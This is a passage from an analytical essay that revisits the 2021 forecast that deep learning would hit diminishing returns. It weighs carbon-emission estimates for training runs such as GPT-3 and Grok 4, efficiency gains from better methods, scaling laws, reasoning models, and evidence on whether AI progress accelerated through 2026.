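This is close to what the 2021 article argued, except that growth now becomes unaffordable at about $1 trillion a year for an industry. Epoch AI's conclusion is also milder. It expects compute to grow more slowly but sees no reason to expect progress to stop, because even with flat spending, companies would add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could go on training new models.

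### The carbon estimate and its critics

The article converted compute to emissions using a conversion from Strubell and colleagues. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, objected twice. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the earlier study's largest estimate and found it 88 times too high.

That estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs to find a better one. Strubell and colleagues started from the published number of training steps and assumed that each step took as long as it would for a full-sized model. This gave 274,120 hours on eight ordinary GPUs, and emissions of 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. KDnuggets' *The Difficulty of Estimating the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (2022) explains that Google actually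 ran the search on its own, more efficient chips in an efficient data center, and tested the designs on very small stand-in models. The corrected figure was 3.2 tonnes.

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) quoted the article's comparison with New York City and blamed it on "faulty estimates" in the earlier study. But the 88-fold error applies to the architecture search, which the article's forecast does not appear to depend on. According to the 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues based their costs on training with Nvidia's V100 processors, and the original figures roughly match the V100 case in the earlier study.

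GPT-3 provides a better test, because OpenAI trained it on V100s and Patterson and colleagues published its energy use. Training used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes, or about 1,760 tonnes per 10²⁴ FLOP. The article's forecast works out at 450 tonnes per 10²⁴ FLOP. At GPT-3's rate, training with 10²⁸ FLOP would have emitted nearly 18 million tonnes, about four times the forecast. Much of the gap may come from differences in how FLOP are counted, since GPT-3's total leaves out capacity that the processors did not use. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to think the forecast was far too high for 2020 hardware.

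Patterson and colleagues were on firmer ground when they objected to extrapolating from fixed hardware. They calculated that a developer in 2021 could match the quality of a 2017 translation model with 747 times lower emissions:

- a better network design saved a factor of 4.2
- processors designed for machine learning saved 13.7
- a data center with less overhead saved 1.4
- cleaner electricity saved about 9

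Not all of these gains can continue. Google's data centers already used only about 10 percent more energy than their computers did, so little overhead was left to cut, and a company can move to a clean grid only once. The starting point, a graphics chip in an average data center, was also unfavorable.

### Emissions from Grok 4

xAI's choices for Grok 4 show how much depends on developers following this advice. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours. The calculation starts from the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, roughly doubles it for other equipment, adds 20 percent for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that the average draw is three-quarters of the peak. For each FLOP, Grok 4 took between six and seven times less energy than GPT-3. However, xAI ran its data center on natural gas, which emits more carbon per kilowatt-hour than the average US supply did in 2020.

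| | FLOP | CO₂ (tonnes) | CO₂ per 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent error, 2020 projection | 10²⁸ | 4.5 million | 450 tonnes | $10 million |
| 5 percent error, 2022 projection | 10²⁶ | 45,000 | 450 tonnes | $10 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 552 | 1,760 tonnes | $15 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 154,000 | 310 tonnes | $1 million |

The forecast was much more accurate for carbon emissions than for cost. Training Grok 4 cost a tenth as much per FLOP as the forecast assumed, but emissions per FLOP were only about a third lower. The training run emitted 154,000 tonnes, which is some 280 times GPT-3's total and about one day of New York City's emissions by the article's measure. The same run would have emitted about 27,000 tonnes on electricity as clean as Google's supply in Oklahoma in 2021.

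Patterson and colleagues had predicted that emissions from all training would decline by 2030 if the whole field adopted their practices. So far emissions have risen. As of 2025, the power needed to train the leading models was doubling every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improved by only about 40 percent a year. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that strategies for reducing carbon had failed to curb the overall impact. It also found that replacing chips often saves electricity, but that making the new ones causes emissions and uses up metals, which operating figures leave out. The 2030 prediction can still come true, but the whole field has not adopted the practices it depends on.

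### One run and the whole industry

The article's forecast covers a single training run, but most of the energy used for machine learning goes to other work. In sample weeks from 2019 to 2021, machine learning used 10 to 15 percent of Google's energy. About three-fifths of that went to answering users' requests and two-fifths to training, including research and experiments. Applying those shares to Google's total energy use in 2020 gives an estimated 0.6 to 0.9 terawatt-hours for training, compared with 0.31 terawatt-hours for Grok 4's final run alone.

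Epoch AI's figures on computing capacity allow a rough estimate of the electricity use and emissions of all AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity and computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. The world had the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s in operation. If other companies' equipment needed as much power for the same computing, and all of it ran at three-quarters of capacity, AI would use 88 to 118 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At the average US carbon intensity of 2020, generating that electricity would emit 38 to 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

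By the article's measure, this equals 8 to 11 months of New York City's emissions. The true figure could be higher because OpenAI's chips were newer and probably more efficient than average. It could also be lower where companies use clean electricity. Grok 4's final training run would account for about 0.3 percent of the industry's electricity use for a year.

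## How progress continued and whether returns diminished

Thompson and colleagues expected rising costs to force researchers either to find more efficient methods or to let progress languish. Developers instead paid the higher costs while also improving their methods, and progress sped up. Some of the remedies in "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" contributed much more to this than others, and the authors had thought the most important one was a long way off.

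### What became of the remedies

Specialized chips kept improving, and the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about 50% a year since 2023, although the article warned that specialization would also run into diminishing returns. For the longer term, the article pointed to entirely different hardware, such as analog, optical or quantum systems, but developers still train the leading models on conventional digital chips.

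"Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" pointed out that a smaller network is cheaper to use but often more expensive to train. Developers now make that trade deliberately. For any amount of compute, a certain ratio of data to parameters gives the lowest error. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models exceed that ratio by up to 100 times. These models are smaller than their training budgets would allow, so each use costs less.

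The predicted return to expert knowledge has not happened in model design. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes current methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. People now apply their expertise to choosing data and to the tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Anthropic runs thousands of such task environments, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

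### One model for many tasks

The article discussed broad reuse, which it called meta-learning. Instead of building separate systems to recognize dogs, cats and cars, a developer would train one system on everything and use it many times. Thompson and colleagues were doubtful because image recognition systems performed poorly on unfamiliar data. In one experiment, showing the same objects in different poses nearly halved a system's accuracy. They inferred that a comprehensive system might need an enormous amount of data, and judged the promise of meta-learning "far from being realized".

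"Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns" was right that progress would require far more data. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, had about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest models today use hundreds of trillions, according to Patel and Han. Developers were able to gather that much. They first train a model to predict the next token in this text, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt it to programming, research and other work.

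This changed the economics behind the forecast. A company that trains an ImageNet classifier has to recover the cost from people who want photographs classified, whereas a company that trains a general model can recover it from anyone with a use for text, code or images. If ten million people pay for a model that cost $500 million to train, the training cost is $50 per person. Better models also attract more customers, whose payments help to fund the next training run. The cost of reaching 5 percent error on ImageNet hardly matters to such a business, and OpenAI sold GPT-5.4 despite its 27 percent error on that benchmark.

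### How much better methods saved

In 2020, Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. Later estimates for language models are of the same order of magnitude. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an earlier finding that better methods double what each FLOP can achieve about every eight months. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and found that matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times as much compute.

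Patel and Han instead ran an experiment, training small models on selected combinations of each year's published training recipe and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training techniques reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44.

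| Estimate | Measured on | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet | 10 times in three years | 2.2 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | prediction of text | 2 times in eight months | 2.8 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 7.5 times, early 2023 to late 2024 | 3.4 times |
| Patel and Han | ten easy tests, small models | 44 times, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 times |

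These rates cannot be assumed to hold for models of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little for small models and more as training compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by a group that included Gundlach and Thompson, tested this. An earlier estimate had credited better methods with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but in small models the group could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering, in contrast, helps small models most, because large ones have room for lower-quality material.

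Developers therefore got much of the efficiency gain only if they also bought more compute. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model design research was making larger amounts of compute usable at all, by preventing failures that appear as networks and data centers grow.

More recent evidence suggests that methods played a larger role. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable available, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than the 2022 revision projected for an image classifier with 5 percent error. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the total includes training after pretraining. A commenter there notes that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

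### The sense in which returns diminish

Researchers usually measure the return on compute in pretraining by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model predicting the word "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 and 100 percent gives zero. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test.

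Gundlach and colleagues use this scaling law for language models:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × compute^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the floor, since text is partly unpredictable. Halving the excess above the floor takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88, times the compute. The exponent is therefore about 6.5, between the fourth power of the 2021 article's theory and the ninth power of its ImageNet data. Equal reductions become steadily more expensive:

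| Excess loss | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 14 |
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 88 |

The article was right that returns diminish in this sense. But the formula shows what a reduction in loss requires, not how useful it is, and successive reductions can become more useful even as they get smaller. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that errs on 2 percent of steps completes the task 13 percent of the time. With a 1 percent error rate it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and with a 0.5 percent error rate, 61 percent. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability.

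The research organization METR tracks the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length doubled about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as METR had first estimated.

A model can also gain a new skill with only a tiny change in its average loss. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of arithmetic. A model has to work out the rules to predict arithmetic tokens well, but doing so barely changes the average because ordinary text contains few of those tokens.

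Scores on difficult tests have risen quickly. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2 with tools. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

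These large gains in ability don't contradict the power law. Scores on a hard test tend to stay near zero, climb steeply once models reach the level of its questions, and flatten near the top. Steady improvement in the models can produce all three phases.

### Spending compute on the answer

Since 2024, developers have had a second way to improve performance by using more compute. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, whereas earlier language models usually answered at once. Each additional token takes another pass through the network, so letting the same model work for longer uses more compute and can produce a better answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to use these extra steps productively.

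Reinforcement learning and longer answers improved OpenAI's models more than better pretraining alone did. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o1's kind of reasoning, had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

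A developer pays for pretraining before anyone knows how useful the model will be, but pays for reasoning one question at a time and can reserve it for questions that need it. Returns still diminish, though. Gundlach and colleagues adopt a simple model in which performance stays the same when training compute doubles and the compute for answers halves. If that model is right, extra reasoning follows the same power law.

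### Thompson's later position

Thompson still holds that returns diminish, but he and his colleagues now draw a different conclusion. "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. One developer spends 3.6 times as much every year, while the other never spends more than $1,000.

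The developer that spends more pulls ahead at first. Eventually, increasing its budget reduces the loss so little that the cheap model, helped by the same chips and methods, begins to catch up. With the formula above, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the higher-spending developer now spends more than $300 million on a model. With an older scaling law that has a flatter slope, the gap peaks after about ten years.

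The gap closes faster for people who only want to use a model, because the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found some support for this in commercial models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, whose MMLU-Pro scores moved closer to the best. Their evidence on training was inconclusive, and among models of a fixed size, the gap to the leaders appeared constant or growing.

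In 2021, diminishing returns were a reason to expect progress to stall, but by 2025 they had become a reason to expect advanced AI to be cheap and widespread. Limits on computing power alone might then not contain it. The 2025 conclusion assumes that methods keep improving 2.8-fold a year, a rate the 2021 projections did not include.

The convergence also depends on measuring the gap as a difference. In the same calculation, the cheap model's excess loss is about twice the leader's after three years and seven times after ten. If usefulness depends on how long a model can work without a mistake, the ratio may matter more, and the leader's advantage would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. They also acknowledge that small differences can decide competitions, and that reinforcement learning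 may teach models skills that no amount of imitating human text would.

Mertens and colleagues attribute more of the progress to spending on compute. Their study covers models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and separates the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent but a score of 90 percent only to 95 percent. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. By contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fiftyfold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

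Their figure for the frontier may be too high. They compare Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, with GPT-4.5, and estimate that compute among top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. If that is the ratio between these two models, GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Even a 500-fold increase would far outweigh the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, so the ranking probably holds. However, the data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new, and the compute estimates count only parameters and training text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that better methods had come to dominate the growth in capability.

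### Did progress accelerate?

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to the months when developers expanded reinforcement learning and began using more compute to generate answers. One of its four measures, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The index ranks models well, but its units depend on the statistical method, so twice as many points per year does not necessarily mean twice as much usefulness.

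Pretraining loss has a fixed mathematical meaning and is not capped at 100 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The probability that a model assigned to the correct next token, averaged as a geometric mean, rose from 40 percent for GPT-4o to 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

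If compute grows at a steady percentage rate, a power law predicts that loss will fall more slowly each year. The acceleration therefore means that OpenAI increased compute faster, improved its data and methods faster, or had been doing unusually badly before. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favors the last explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model of spring 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that view, part of the steep drop came from delayed gains and will not continue. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the acceleration is a measurement artifact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

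Loss also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among downloadable reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, with no figures for training compute, so it cannot show whether a given increase in compute now produces a larger improvement than it used to.

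Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply, show a much smaller acceleration. The company uses a different test, so only the trends are comparable. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, its models' loss fell by about 0.02 a year. Between Mythos Preview and an unreleased model from November 2026, it fell at a rate of about 0.04 a year, a twofold acceleration compared with OpenAI's sevenfold.
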